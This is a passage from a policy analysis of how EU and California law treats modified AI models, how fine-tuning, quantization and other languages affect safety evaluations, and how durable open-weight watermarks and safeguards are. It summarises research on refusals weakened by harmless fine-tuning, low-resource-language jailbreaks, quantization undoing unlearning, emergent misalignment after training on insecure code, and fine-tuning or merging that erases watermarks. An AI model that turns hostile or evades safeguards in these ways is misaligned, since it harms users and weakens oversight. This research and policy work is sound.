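This approach can't simply replace the one-third rule. A modified recruitment tool can be compared with its intended purpose and initial assessment, but a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. The test for high-risk systems is also largely untried. According to Mayer Brown, the Digital Omnibus postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. Systems in service before the applicable date are generally covered only if their design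 changes significantly afterwards, which gives their owners a reason to avoid major improvements.

### California's two approaches

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024, would have kept the original developer responsible for most modified copies. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. A company that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million to fine-tune such a model would have become the developer of a new covered model.

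A model with smaller changes would have been a "covered model derivative", as would an unmodified copy or a copy combined with other software. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent its model and the derivatives from causing or materially enabling critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

The line of 3 × 10^25 was nearly a third of the bill's main compute threshold, much like the fixed lines in the EU's draft. Below the line, an outsider's modification usually creates no new duty for anyone in the EU, whereas SB 1047 would have given the original developer a reason to consider, before release, what others might do with the model. Developers who publish their weights objected that they would be responsible for changes they could neither see nor stop. That objection is strong for modifications nobody could have predicted, but much weaker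 for cheap, well-known ones that a developer could test before release.

SB 53 has no derivative clauses. It requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" frontier model but doesn't define the phrase. The largest developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to require a report, so they write their own test, but outsiders can read and criticise it.

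An outside firm that fine-tunes a frontier model probably has no duties under SB 53 if only its own compute counts, though the law's wording leaves this uncertain. The table compares how the four sets of rules treat an outside firm that does a small amount of fine-tuning.

| Rules | What makes a modification significant | Who is responsible after a small fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Significant change, normally more than a third of the original compute | Usually nobody for the change; the original provider only for its own version |
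| EU, high-risk systems | Unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | The modifier, if the change is substantial |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million | The original developer |
| California's SB 53 | "Substantially modified", without a definition | Probably nobody, if only the modifier's own compute counts |

### How high should the bar be?

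The European Commission says its high threshold lets most developers build on existing models without excessive regulatory burden. In the worked example, the firm spent about $5 on computation. Requiring it to write technical documentation and a copyright policy for that change could cost far more than the change itself. A firm outside the EU would also have to appoint a representative there.

The compute test also lets firms know their legal position before they start training, which a test based on behaviour could not. CERRE warns that, for high-risk systems, too broad a definition of substantial modification could discourage companies from improving their products. A firm might leave a known fault in place to avoid another assessment.

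Hacker and Holweg describe a case the bar can miss, in which a company fine-tunes a model with systemic risk on hate speech. The original provider did not make the change, and the company may have used far too little compute to become a provider. A chatbot isn't normally a high-risk system either, so the rules for those systems wouldn't apply. The modified model may be much more harmful than the original, but nobody has to carry out the safety evaluations that the Act requires for models with systemic risk. The problem is more than hypothetical, because even a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards.

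Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold but add a "consequence scan", a structured check for major new risks. A modifier would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the scan found such a risk. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would usually pass the scan, while fine-tuning on hate speech would not. They would apply the scan even to changes that don't alter the weights, such as connecting a model to a nuclear regulator's documents.

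The scan would catch cases where the danger is obvious from the data or the purpose. It would work less well for the effects that Hacker and Holweg themselves cite, where a little fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour in ways its maker did not intend. A firm can find such changes only by testing the modified model. The scan would also remove some of the certainty that makes the compute rule attractive, since two firms could disagree about what counts as a major risk.

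The high threshold is easier to defend for documentation than for safety. A modifier that uses a lot of compute has normally used a lot of data, so it has more to disclose about copyright and training content. Safety risk doesn't grow in proportion to data in the same way. The EU could keep the one-third threshold for documentation and require a short safety test after any fine-tuning of a model with systemic risk. This test would not apply to the firm with the 8-billion-parameter model.

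The Commission may already be able to move in this direction, because its guidelines make the one-third threshold only indicative and the underlying test covers any significant change in systemic risk. However, in its published answers to common questions, the Commission tells modifiers that they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third of the original compute. A small firm that relied on that answer would have good reason to complain if the Commission later treated a $5 fine-tuning as a new model.

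## Do evaluation results still hold after a model is changed?

A test result describes one version of a model under one set of conditions. Careful quantization to 8 bits, and often to 4, barely changes a model's capability scores. Safety results are more fragile, because fine-tuning a model on harmless data or prompting it in another language can weaken its refusals. Giving a model tools or letting it reason longer can push it past a capability threshold without changing its weights.

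### What an evaluation triggers in law

In the EU, an evaluation can bring a model under the strictest rules for general-purpose AI. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if benchmarks or other suitable tools show that it has high-impact capabilities. When the Commission itself designates a model as posing systemic risk, it must consider the criteria in *Annex XIII*, which include benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the tools the model can use.

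Once a model has this status, *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires its provider to evaluate it with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also reproduced by the institute, sets out one way to comply. This code is voluntary, like the separate code on marking AI content.

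Signatories define risk tiers based on measurable capabilities and decide in advance which safeguards each tier requires. They may release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

California and New York leave more decisions to the company. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. New York's original RAISE Act required a "safety and security protocol" with detailed testing procedures, but Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended Act requires a framework like California's.

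| Rule | Who chooses the threshold | What a result can trigger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 51 and Annex XIII | The Commission | Classification as a model with systemic risk |
| AI Act, Article 55 | No fixed threshold | A duty to reduce the risks found |
| EU safety chapter | The company, which must justify its choice to the AI Office | Extra safeguards, or a decision not to release |
| SB 53 and RAISE | The company | Whatever the company's published framework promises |

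### What a test result assumes

All these rules rely on the tested model behaving like the one people use. But a company might test a 16-bit model in English with a simple prompt, then serve a 4-bit version to Tamil speakers who connect it to a web browser.

The EU safety chapter partly addresses this problem by defining a "model" to include all the versions that together create the risk, such as the most advanced, the least safeguarded and the widely used ones. If most customers get a quantized version, the assessment should therefore cover that version's behaviour. According to Recital 111 of the AI Act, people may also understand a model's full abilities better after its release.

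A mismatch between the tested model and a modified copy matters more for some tests than for others. Capability tests aim to measure the most a model can do, so a result for the full-precision version is usually a cautious estimate of what a weaker copy can do. A refusal result can't be assumed to be cautious in the same way, because a less capable copy can be more likely to help with a dangerous request.

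Poor test conditions can make even a capability result useless. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, ran four benchmarks on 33 models for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. DeepSeek's R1 scored 7% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, compared with the 72% DeepSeek had reported, because it kept running out of tokens before it could submit an answer.

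The researchers acknowledge that this test was broken and present their table only as an illustration, but it shows how an error could have legal effect. They suggest saving money by exempting models that score below 65% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, from further tests. R1, one of the strongest models of early 2025, scored 50% under the faulty conditions, so a regulator following this procedure would have exempted it.

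### Quantization and pruning

The largest studies of quantization find little loss of capability at moderate precision. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtic, Marques and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 500,000 evaluations on the Llama 3.1 family. An 8-bit floating-point format caused essentially no loss at any model size, and a well-tuned 8-bit integer format reduced accuracy by 1–3%. Quantizing only the weights, to 4 bits, worked almost as well as the 8-bit formats.

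*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) tested reasoning models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, in which a small error early in a long solution can spoil the rest. It again found almost no loss with 8-bit weights and activations (the intermediate results of the computation), or with 4-bit weights alone. Lower precision carried a significant risk of loss, which depended on the model's size and origin and the task's difficulty.

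Safety behaviour follows a similar pattern in some studies. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024) compared five compression methods on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including fairness, privacy and toxic language. Models quantized to 4 bits behaved much like the originals, and moderate quantization sometimes improved fairness. At 3 bits, trustworthiness fell sharply. Pruning did more harm than quantization, and removing half of the weights caused a significant decline.

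*Q-resafe* (2025) found that common quantization methods can weaken a model's safety training, and it presents a repair that brings safety close to its original level. The results depend on the quantization method and the data used to calibrate it, so a company that knows only that its model was quantized to 4 bits cannot infer that it still refuses the same requests as before.

"Unlearning", further training that developers sometimes use to try to make a model forget dangerous or private information, is a safeguard especially vulnerable to rounding. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that models trained to forget without losing their general usefulness retained, on average, 21% of the unwanted knowledge before 4-bit quantization and 83% after it.

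This happens because this kind of unlearning changes each weight only slightly. Suppose the quantized format can store only multiples of 0.1. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.48, both values round to 0.5 and the change is lost. A company that tested the full-precision model would conclude that the knowledge was gone, while its customers used a quantized version that still had most of it. This is an exception to the rule that testing at full precision does not underestimate the quantized model's capabilities.

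### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even if the new data contains nothing dangerous. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Of 330 harmful requests, GPT-3.5 Turbo fulfilled 5.5% before the fine-tuning and 31.8% after it. Llama 2 7B Chat went from 0.3% to 16.1%.

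A plausible explanation is that the new examples train the model to help and almost never to refuse. The models are old, and newer safety training may hold up better. But a consequence scan like the one Hacker and Holweg propose would probably miss the problem, because anyone inspecting the Alpaca dataset would see only recipes, summaries and similar requests.

Retesting a model once after fine-tuning may not be enough to show whether its earlier evaluation results still hold. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up led to surprisingly different safety results. A firm that fine-tunes its model every month would therefore need to test each new version, preferably several times.

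Narrow training can also have broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave hostile or otherwise misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to programming about 20% of the time. A comparison model trained on secure code gave almost none. This is encouraging for companies with clean data, but a company with a lot of old code might not know about every flaw in it.

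Capability thresholds cannot detect such changes. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes adding a second trigger based on tests for harmful behaviour. The more expensive tests would apply only to models that are already fairly capable or meant for high-risk fields. This would fill a gap, but safety behaviour is what fine-tuning changes most easily, so the second trigger would need more frequent testing than the first.

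### Languages other than English

Companies have traditionally done most of their safety training in English, and some of its effect is lost in other languages. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 with harmful questions in several languages, without any trick to get around the safeguards. The models were about three times as likely to give harmful answers in languages with little training data as in widely used ones.

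*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) reports a much larger effect. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of 520 harmful requests in English, but it complied with 79% in at least one of several less widely used languages. The 79% figure is relevant to deliberate evasion, because someone evading safeguards can try each language in turn. For a person who writes in Zulu because they speak it, the relevant figure is the Zulu rate, 53%.

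More recent evidence suggests a smaller gap, at least for some models. In 2025, government AI safety institutes from several countries jointly tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. On average, safeguards were only slightly weaker in other languages than in English. The gap varied with the language and the type of harm, so safeguards in one language could still be seriously weak even though the average gap was small.

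*How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024) found that quantization reduced Japanese scores on automatic tests by 1.7% on average, but human judges who compared answers to realistic requests reported a 16% drop. A company that relied on the automatic tests would have underestimated the loss in quality for its Japanese users.

### Tools, prompting and longer reasoning

A model's programming score depends heavily on the software around it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) notes that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of real software faults with an early set-up that retrieved relevant files for it, and 28.3% with software that let it work through each problem in stages. A test run in good faith with the first set-up would have underestimated the model's performance with the second by a factor of about ten.

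Longer reasoning can have a similar, though smaller, effect. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) made a 32-billion-parameter model continue reasoning when it would otherwise have stopped too early. The model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 50% to 57% with no change to its weights.

Not every addition to a model helps much. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025) tested the effect of telling models to think step by step before answering difficult science questions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which already reason by default, improved by only about 3% and took considerably longer. Better prompts therefore matter less for such models than new tools do, but even a gain of three percentage points can take a model across a threshold.

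### A score just below the threshold

Hobbhahn and colleagues combine four benchmark results into one score:

S = 2.60a + 3.27b + 2.30c + 1.98d − 5.25

Here a is the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, b on GPQA Diamond, c on the hardest part of a mathematics test and d on a programming test. The researchers use GPT-4o's score of 0.993 as an example threshold. Mistral Large scored 0.942, just below it.

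Suppose Mistral later finds a better prompt, which raises the model's result on GPQA Diamond by three percentage points. This adds 3.27 × 0.03, or about 0.098, to the score, bringing it to 1.040. The model is now above the threshold, although nobody has trained it further. An increase of 1.6 points, which is four more correct answers out of 198, would have been enough.

The researchers also tested their ranking against random errors in the benchmark results. Errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 points reversed the order of only 9 of the 528 pairs of models, so the method ranks models well. But applying a legal threshold requires knowing whether one model is above or below it, and an error of 2.5 points could change the answer for Mistral Large.

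A safety margin deals with this by treating a model as if it had crossed the threshold a little early. One way to set the margin is

m = g + 1.645 √(s² + e²)

where g is the gain expected before the next test, s is the uncertainty about that gain, and e is the error in the measurement. The factor 1.645 makes the margin large enough in 95% of cases if the errors follow a normal distribution.

Suppose similar models have gained an average of 0.30 in the six months after a test, or about three points on each of the four benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 0.15. With a measurement error of 0.10, the margin is 0.60, so the company or regulator should act at a score of about 0.40 instead of 0.993.

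The drawback is that more models need a full assessment. In the researchers' table, nine of the 33 models score at least 0.993, and another five score between 0.40 and 0.993. Those five include GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI built to be small and cheap. The EU safety chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so five extra assessments would take about 100 business days of team time. Some of these models would never have crossed the threshold.

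More frequent testing allows a smaller margin. If the company tests twice as often, every three months, the expected gain halves to 0.15 and its standard deviation falls to about 0.11. The margin is then 0.39, and only three extra models need an assessment.

The same arithmetic would work for tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, but companies have less data on how quickly scores on those tests rise after a model is released.

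### How the EU safety chapter deals with change

Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to bring out a model's full abilities during testing, which evaluators call elicitation. They must try at least as hard as the people who might misuse the model, and give it tools equivalent to those it will have in use. They can also fine-tune it or let it reason for longer. Elicitation reduces the margin a company needs, because the score already includes gains that testing would otherwise miss.

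Hobbhahn and colleagues instead want every company to use the same simple prompts and a small set of standard tools, because they only need to compare models with one another. This makes results comparable and harder to manipulate, but it can miss a model whose maker has built much better tools for it. A regulator could use the standard test to choose which models need a safety assessment, then require strong elicitation in that assessment.

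Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that accounts for later improvements to the model, imperfect tests and safeguards that may fail. It sets no number or formula, so the margin can vary with the kind of risk, but two companies with the same evidence could choose very different margins. Each company has to justify its choice in the report it sends to the AI Office. That report would be more informative if the company also had to publish how much its earlier models had improved after release.

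The chapter also requires signatories to state in advance what would invalidate their assessment. They must update the report if one of those conditions occurs or if the model's abilities, tendencies or tools change materially. Measure 7.6 lists as examples further training, new tools and more computation at the time of use. If a signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version.

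Quantization is not among the examples, and the chapter doesn't mention the language of the tests. Either could still require an update, because a material change in behaviour requires one whatever its cause. But a company may not know whether quantization has materially changed its model until it has tested the quantized version. Signatories have to run lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life, but they choose the points themselves. Making every change of precision a trigger point would close this gap with little extra work.

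A signatory must also send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model will replace them within a month. This deadline doesn't apply to its less capable models, even if far more people use them.

### Models that count as similarly safe

Full assessments for every cheaper copy of a model would be wasteful, so Appendix 2 offers a shorter route. A signatory can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" if it compares well with a reference model that has already passed a full assessment or was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025. The new model must meet three conditions for the risk in question:

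- The company foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause harm.
- Its scores on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities are no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- The company knows of no other difference that could foreseeably increase the risk materially.

A model that qualifies does not need evaluation by independent outside evaluators, and if it qualifies for every risk, the six-month updates no longer apply. The company must know the reference model well. The chapter assumes it does if it developed that model. Any other company needs all the information required for a full assessment, including the weights.

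A quantized copy of a company's own model is an obvious candidate, since its capability scores will normally be equal or slightly lower. For most copies, this seems sensible. But the quick tests measure abilities, and the evidence on quantization, pruning and fine-tuning suggests that a model's refusals can weaken independently of its abilities. Only the third condition covers refusals, and it depends on what the company knows or could foresee. A company that never tests the copy's refusals won't know of any difference. Adding a short refusal test to the second condition would solve this with little extra work.

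The comparison could also drift, because the chapter allows minor increases in ability that don't materially raise the risk. If each new model could serve as the reference for the next, ten increases of one point would add up to ten points without a full comparison with the first model. The chapter limits this by requiring a reference model to have completed the full assessment process, but it is unclear whether a shortened assessment is enough. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

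### How often companies test again

The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the frameworks of five companies in November 2025. Three of them show how differently companies decide when to repeat a test:

| Framework | When the company tests again |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | After a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements |
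| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | When an update or a new way of releasing the model makes the earlier report no longer applicable |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | When a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better |

Google's first framework, from 2024, also set numerical thresholds for repeating evaluations. These were a sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better training methods) or three months of progress in fine-tuning. The later version replaced these thresholds with a judgement about the model. Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026 and now plans to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

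Rules that require retesting after certain events avoid pointless tests of a model that hasn't changed. But somebody has to notice the event, and gradual improvements may never look important enough individually to prompt a test. Testing at fixed intervals catches gradual change but can leave a sudden change untested for months. The EU safety chapter combines the two approaches, which seems better than relying on either alone.

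The American laws set no interval for retesting a model. SB 53 requires large developers to update their frameworks every year (ZwillGen, 2025), but a company can do so without repeating any evaluations. Developers must also send California summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for models they use internally, according to CalMatters. These summaries help the state follow new models before release, but not the versions that customers later modify.

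### Changes made by third parties

Most duties to retest a model fall on the company that developed it. Small modifiers usually don't have these duties in the EU, as the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains, and probably don't in California or New York either.

A company might download a model, fine-tune it on Tamil customer-service conversations, quantize it to 4 bits and connect it to a payment system. Each step is routine, but together they change all four conditions under which the original developer tested the model. Unless the resulting system is high-risk under the AI Act, these laws normally don't require the company to check whether the model still refuses dangerous requests in Tamil.

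The original developer has some responsibility for foreseeing such changes. Under the EU safety chapter, it must consider how others are likely to integrate the model, monitor its use after release, and update its report if that use changes materially. It must also test whether its safeguards withstand fine-tuning by people who want to remove them. These duties cover common changes in general, but the developer doesn't have to test the Tamil version and may never learn that it exists.

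When customers reach a model through the developer's own servers, the developer can more easily see changes in how they use it, such as new tools or much longer reasoning, and can test the model under those conditions. The developer can't see these changes when a copy runs on someone else's computer.

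## What can the law require of a model anyone can download and modify?

The law can require developers to take certain steps before they publish a model's weights, and it can place duties on companies that later build products from them. But lawmakers can't yet rely on a watermark or safeguard inside the weights to last. A watermark usually remains readable after quantization, but fine-tuning and merging often erase it. Fine-tuning can also weaken the safeguards.

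A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watermark every answer, block dangerous requests with separate filters and replace a faulty version. It can do none of this for copies that people have downloaded, and it can't recall them. Any legal duty therefore has to concern either what the developer built into the weights or what later users do with them.

Most text watermarks depend on the software that picks each next word. Someone who downloads only the weights and runs them in a general-purpose program gets unmarked text without deliberately removing anything. Image generators that rely on a separate watermarking library have the same weakness, because a program that doesn't use the library produces unmarked pictures.

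### Training a watermark into the weights

Several research groups have tried to make the model itself favour the watermark's words, so that its text has the mark whatever software runs it. The usual method is a form of distillation:

1. The developer makes a copy of the finished model.
2. The original model computes the probability of each possible next token throughout a large collection of text. Watermark code then raises the probabilities of the tokens on its secret "green" lists.
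3. Training adjusts the copy until it gives those altered probabilities without the code.
4. The developer publishes the copy and keeps the key that the detector needs.

Suppose the original model gives "warm" and "cold" equal probability, and only "warm" is green. At a common watermark strength, the code raises the probability of "warm" to 88%. Training then works as in ordinary distillation, except that the copy learns to match the watermarked probabilities, including the 88% for "warm".

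The copy has to learn the secret lists from examples, which limits how complicated the lists can be. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000 lists if a token's colour depends on the token before it, and about a billion if it depends on the previous two. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that with two preceding tokens, the detector did little better than guessing. Open-weight models therefore need simpler lists, which are less secure.

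Other methods edit the weights directly. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) adds a calculated offset to the model's last layer, which scores possible next tokens. To test a text, the detector runs it through both the marked and the original model and averages log(p_marked / p_original) over all tokens. Text from the marked model scores higher because the offset made its words more likely. The detector found at least 99% of marked texts while wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked ones.

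A legal duty to use this method couldn't cover models that are already public, because the developer must keep the original weights secret. It also couldn't rely on a single threshold to guarantee a fixed rate of false alarms, because the typical score of unmarked text varies with the source.

*Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) describes Stable Signature, a method that fine-tunes an image generator's decoder, the part that produces the final pixels, until a detector can read a chosen code in every picture. Since only the decoder contains the mark, a user who swaps in another decoder would get unmarked pictures.

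### What quantization, merging and fine-tuning do to the mark

In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) ran the first systematic test of whether these marks survive modification. They watermarked Llama 2 7B by several methods, modified each version in ways common among users, and had each modified model write 100 texts of 200 tokens. Quantization to 8 or 4 bits made little difference, and most marks also survived when half the weights were removed. Both operations are designed to keep the model's output close to the original, so they tend to preserve the watermark too.

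Fine-tuning was much more destructive. The detector, set to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked texts, found the main distilled watermark in 99% of texts from the unmodified model, but in only 35% after 500 steps of full fine-tuning on general web text. Detection fell to 76% with a popular method that uses fewer computing resources by training only a small set of added weights.

Newer watermarks last longer but have the same weakness. Xue and colleagues compared their own method with earlier ones on Llama 3 8B. The table shows how many marked texts the detectors found when set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts.

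| Change to the model | Earlier distilled watermark | Xue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 92% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 74–83% | 79–91% |
| Pruning half of the weights | 66–74% | 84–89% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 12% | 28% |
| 300 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics | 20% | 43% |
| 1,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics | 8% | 17% |

A simple calculation suggests why merging lowers detection so much. Suppose marked texts have an average z-score of 4, with a standard deviation of 1, and the detector's threshold is 1.64, which wrongly flags 5% of unmarked texts. The detector then finds about 99% of marked texts. If an equal merge with the unmarked original halves the average score to 2, it finds 64%. If the original makes up 70% of the merge and the average falls in proportion, to 1.2, it finds 33%. Gloaguen and colleagues measured lower rates for these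 two merges, 50% and 17%.

Fine-tuning erases the mark because ordinary text contains green tokens only as often as chance predicts, so each training step on such text makes the model favour them less. When Xue and colleagues fine-tuned a marked model on watermarked text instead, the mark survived. But a company that fine-tunes a model on its own letters or manuals will rarely have a watermarked version of them. Xue and colleagues also strengthened their own watermark by preparing it during training for the changes most likely to erase it.

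Fine-tuning also weakens the watermark most on the subject of the new training data. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, fine-tuned watermarked models on German or mathematics. Detection fell from about 98% to 15–25% on the subject used for fine-tuning and to 28–40% on other subjects. This is a problem for a marking rule because a company that fine-tunes a model for customer service will mostly use it for that. Testing the model on general news text would make its watermark look stronger than it is in practice.

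Merging may be easier to defend against. At each training step, Scharff and colleagues averaged the marked copy with the original in random proportions and trained the copy so that the average would keep the mark. With one common merging method, this raised detection after merging by 25 percentage points on average and up to 51. Training took about 48 chip-hours instead of 16, which is little compute for a model of 8 billion parameters.

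Scharff and colleagues also tested more realistic merges than those with an unmarked original. People usually merge models that share an ancestor, so if the developer watermarked that ancestor, every parent has some of the mark. When the researchers merged two fine-tuned versions of their marked model, the watermark was easier to detect in the merged model than in either parent. This matters because Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, hosts more than 40,000 merged models.

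More training on watermarked text also makes the mark more resistant to fine-tuning, at least in a small model. Gloaguen and colleagues trained GPT-2 on about 9 billion watermarked tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, the detector found 81–91% of marked texts, compared with 48% for the usual method, while wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked texts. Fine-tuning on general web text still reduced detection to about 60%. Gloaguen and colleagues doubt the approach is practical for large models, because it would be expensive and might still not withstand long fine-tuning.

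### Can safeguards last any longer?

Fine-tuning on one ordinary dataset can weaken both a model's refusals and its watermark, two properties a regulator might want to preserve. In a 2023 experiment by Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning a Llama 2 model on the harmless Alpaca instructions weakened its refusals. Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned a watermarked version of Llama 2 on the same instructions. Their detector still found every watermarked news text, but only 70% of the watermarked answers to instructions.

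Developers have tried to make safeguards more durable by changing how they train the finished model. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests covering both harmless and hostile modifications, found that these defences largely failed. This is probably because such training mostly hides the model's knowledge, which a little more training can restore.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning about biology with possible weapons uses by filtering documents about it out of the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They flagged documents with a keyword list, and in one version a small classifier checked some of the flagged documents before removal. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training. The stricter version removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage, and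 the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models resisted relearning the missing subject during up to 300 million tokens of further training. That is more than ten times what safeguards added after training withstood, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't much in absolute terms. Anyone able to train a model for a short time can usually afford to continue. The researchers expect that collecting good training data, which takes money and expertise, will be harder.

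Filtering a fact out of a model's training data doesn't stop the model from using it when a search tool or a user supplies the relevant document. Filtering also seems to work better for specialised knowledge than for general tendencies such as toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests, so it doesn't solve the problem of weakened refusals. O'Brien and colleagues had some success combining filtering with later safeguards, but no combination withstood every test. Their models were small and less capable than other open models of similar size.

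By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* described selecting training data as a state-of-the-art way to make open models safer when modified. It reported that the best methods for making a trained model forget dangerous knowledge withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning.

In October, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) challenged the evidence for filtering, arguing that two models can give identical answers but respond very differently to further training. Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by two weights, a and b. Its output is the same whether both weights are 1, or a is 10 and b is 0.1. But a small training step changes the output in proportion to a² + b², which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second. The second model therefore learns about 50 times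 faster, although both contain the same information.

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models appeared to resist further training, but the October paper reproduced that resistance in an unfiltered model by rearranging its weights in a similar way. It concludes that filtering by itself may give little or no protection against further training. The filtered models did have less knowledge when their training ended, which is useful for people who never modify them. But slow relearning is weak evidence of safety if a developer can produce it without removing any knowledge.

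### What European law asks of open-weight developers

The AI Act exempts many open-source AI systems, but not from the marking duty in Article 50. The European Commission applies that duty to complete systems, such as a chatbot or an image app. A company that publishes only a model, a dataset or a software tool doesn't have to comply, unless what it publishes is itself an AI system. The Commission encourages such companies to build marking into their models where this is proportionate and feasible.

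In practice, the first company to turn the weights into a product usually has to mark the output. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can add an ordinary watermark as the model generates output, so it hardly matters whether fine-tuning has erased a watermark built into the weights. A watermark in the weights is most useful when people run the model on their own computers.

The law is less clear in that case. Suppose one company publishes the weights, volunteers publish a free program that runs any model, and the fan from the earlier example combines the two to write stories. The company has published a model, and the volunteers can argue that their program is only a component. The fan has assembled a working system, but calling someone who writes stories at home its provider would stretch the term, so perhaps nobody has to mark the stories.

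The Code of Practice on marking (Bontcheva and colleagues) also makes allowances for open models. It lets open-source signatories warn users against removing metadata marks instead of prohibiting removal, so that signatories can keep licences that allow users to modify the software freely.

They also don't require signatories to protect a signing key where running the model locally makes this impossible, because a developer can't keep a key secret inside software that it gives to everyone. The signature may still mark a file as AI-generated, but anyone who extracts the key can sign other files in the developer's name.

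The Code encourages signatories that develop models to watermark "at the model level". Bontcheva and colleagues use this term both for a watermark trained into the weights and for one that software adds while the model runs. A developer can therefore follow their advice with code that a user can leave out. Their list of operations that marks must survive omits fine-tuning and merging, so a developer that trains a watermark into its weights could test it thoroughly under the Code without learning whether it survives the most common changes to open models.

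Article 53(2) of the Act has a separate exemption for general-purpose models. If a developer releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights and information about its architecture and use, it doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk. Their developers must also assess and reduce those risks, and the Commission says that marking at model level may be one of the measures they take.

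This makes the 10^25 FLOP threshold especially important for open models. The developer of a capable model below the threshold, such as DeepSeek's R1-Zero, has no duty under the Act to test how easily fine-tuning removes the model's safeguards, unless the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk.

### California's licence clause

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, as passed in 2024, relied on contracts. A company that licensed its generative AI system to others had to require them to preserve the system's ability to add the hidden disclosure. If the company learned that a licensee had removed this ability, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. SB 1000 may since have changed these requirements.

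The clause suits a business with a few known customers. A developer that publishes weights often doesn't know who has downloaded them, so it will rarely learn that someone has disabled the mark. Common open-source licences also grant permission irrevocably. Apache 2.0, for example, lets people modify and share the software without having to keep any particular function. To comply with the original clause, a developer would have needed a more restrictive licence.

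The clause also didn't distinguish deliberate removal from accidental loss. If a company fine-tuned a model on its own documents to get better answers and accidentally erased the watermark in the weights, the model could no longer add the disclosure. The developer would have had to revoke the company's licence on learning of this. A duty to restore the watermark would have been fairer, if the company was able to do so.

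### Who should bear the duty?

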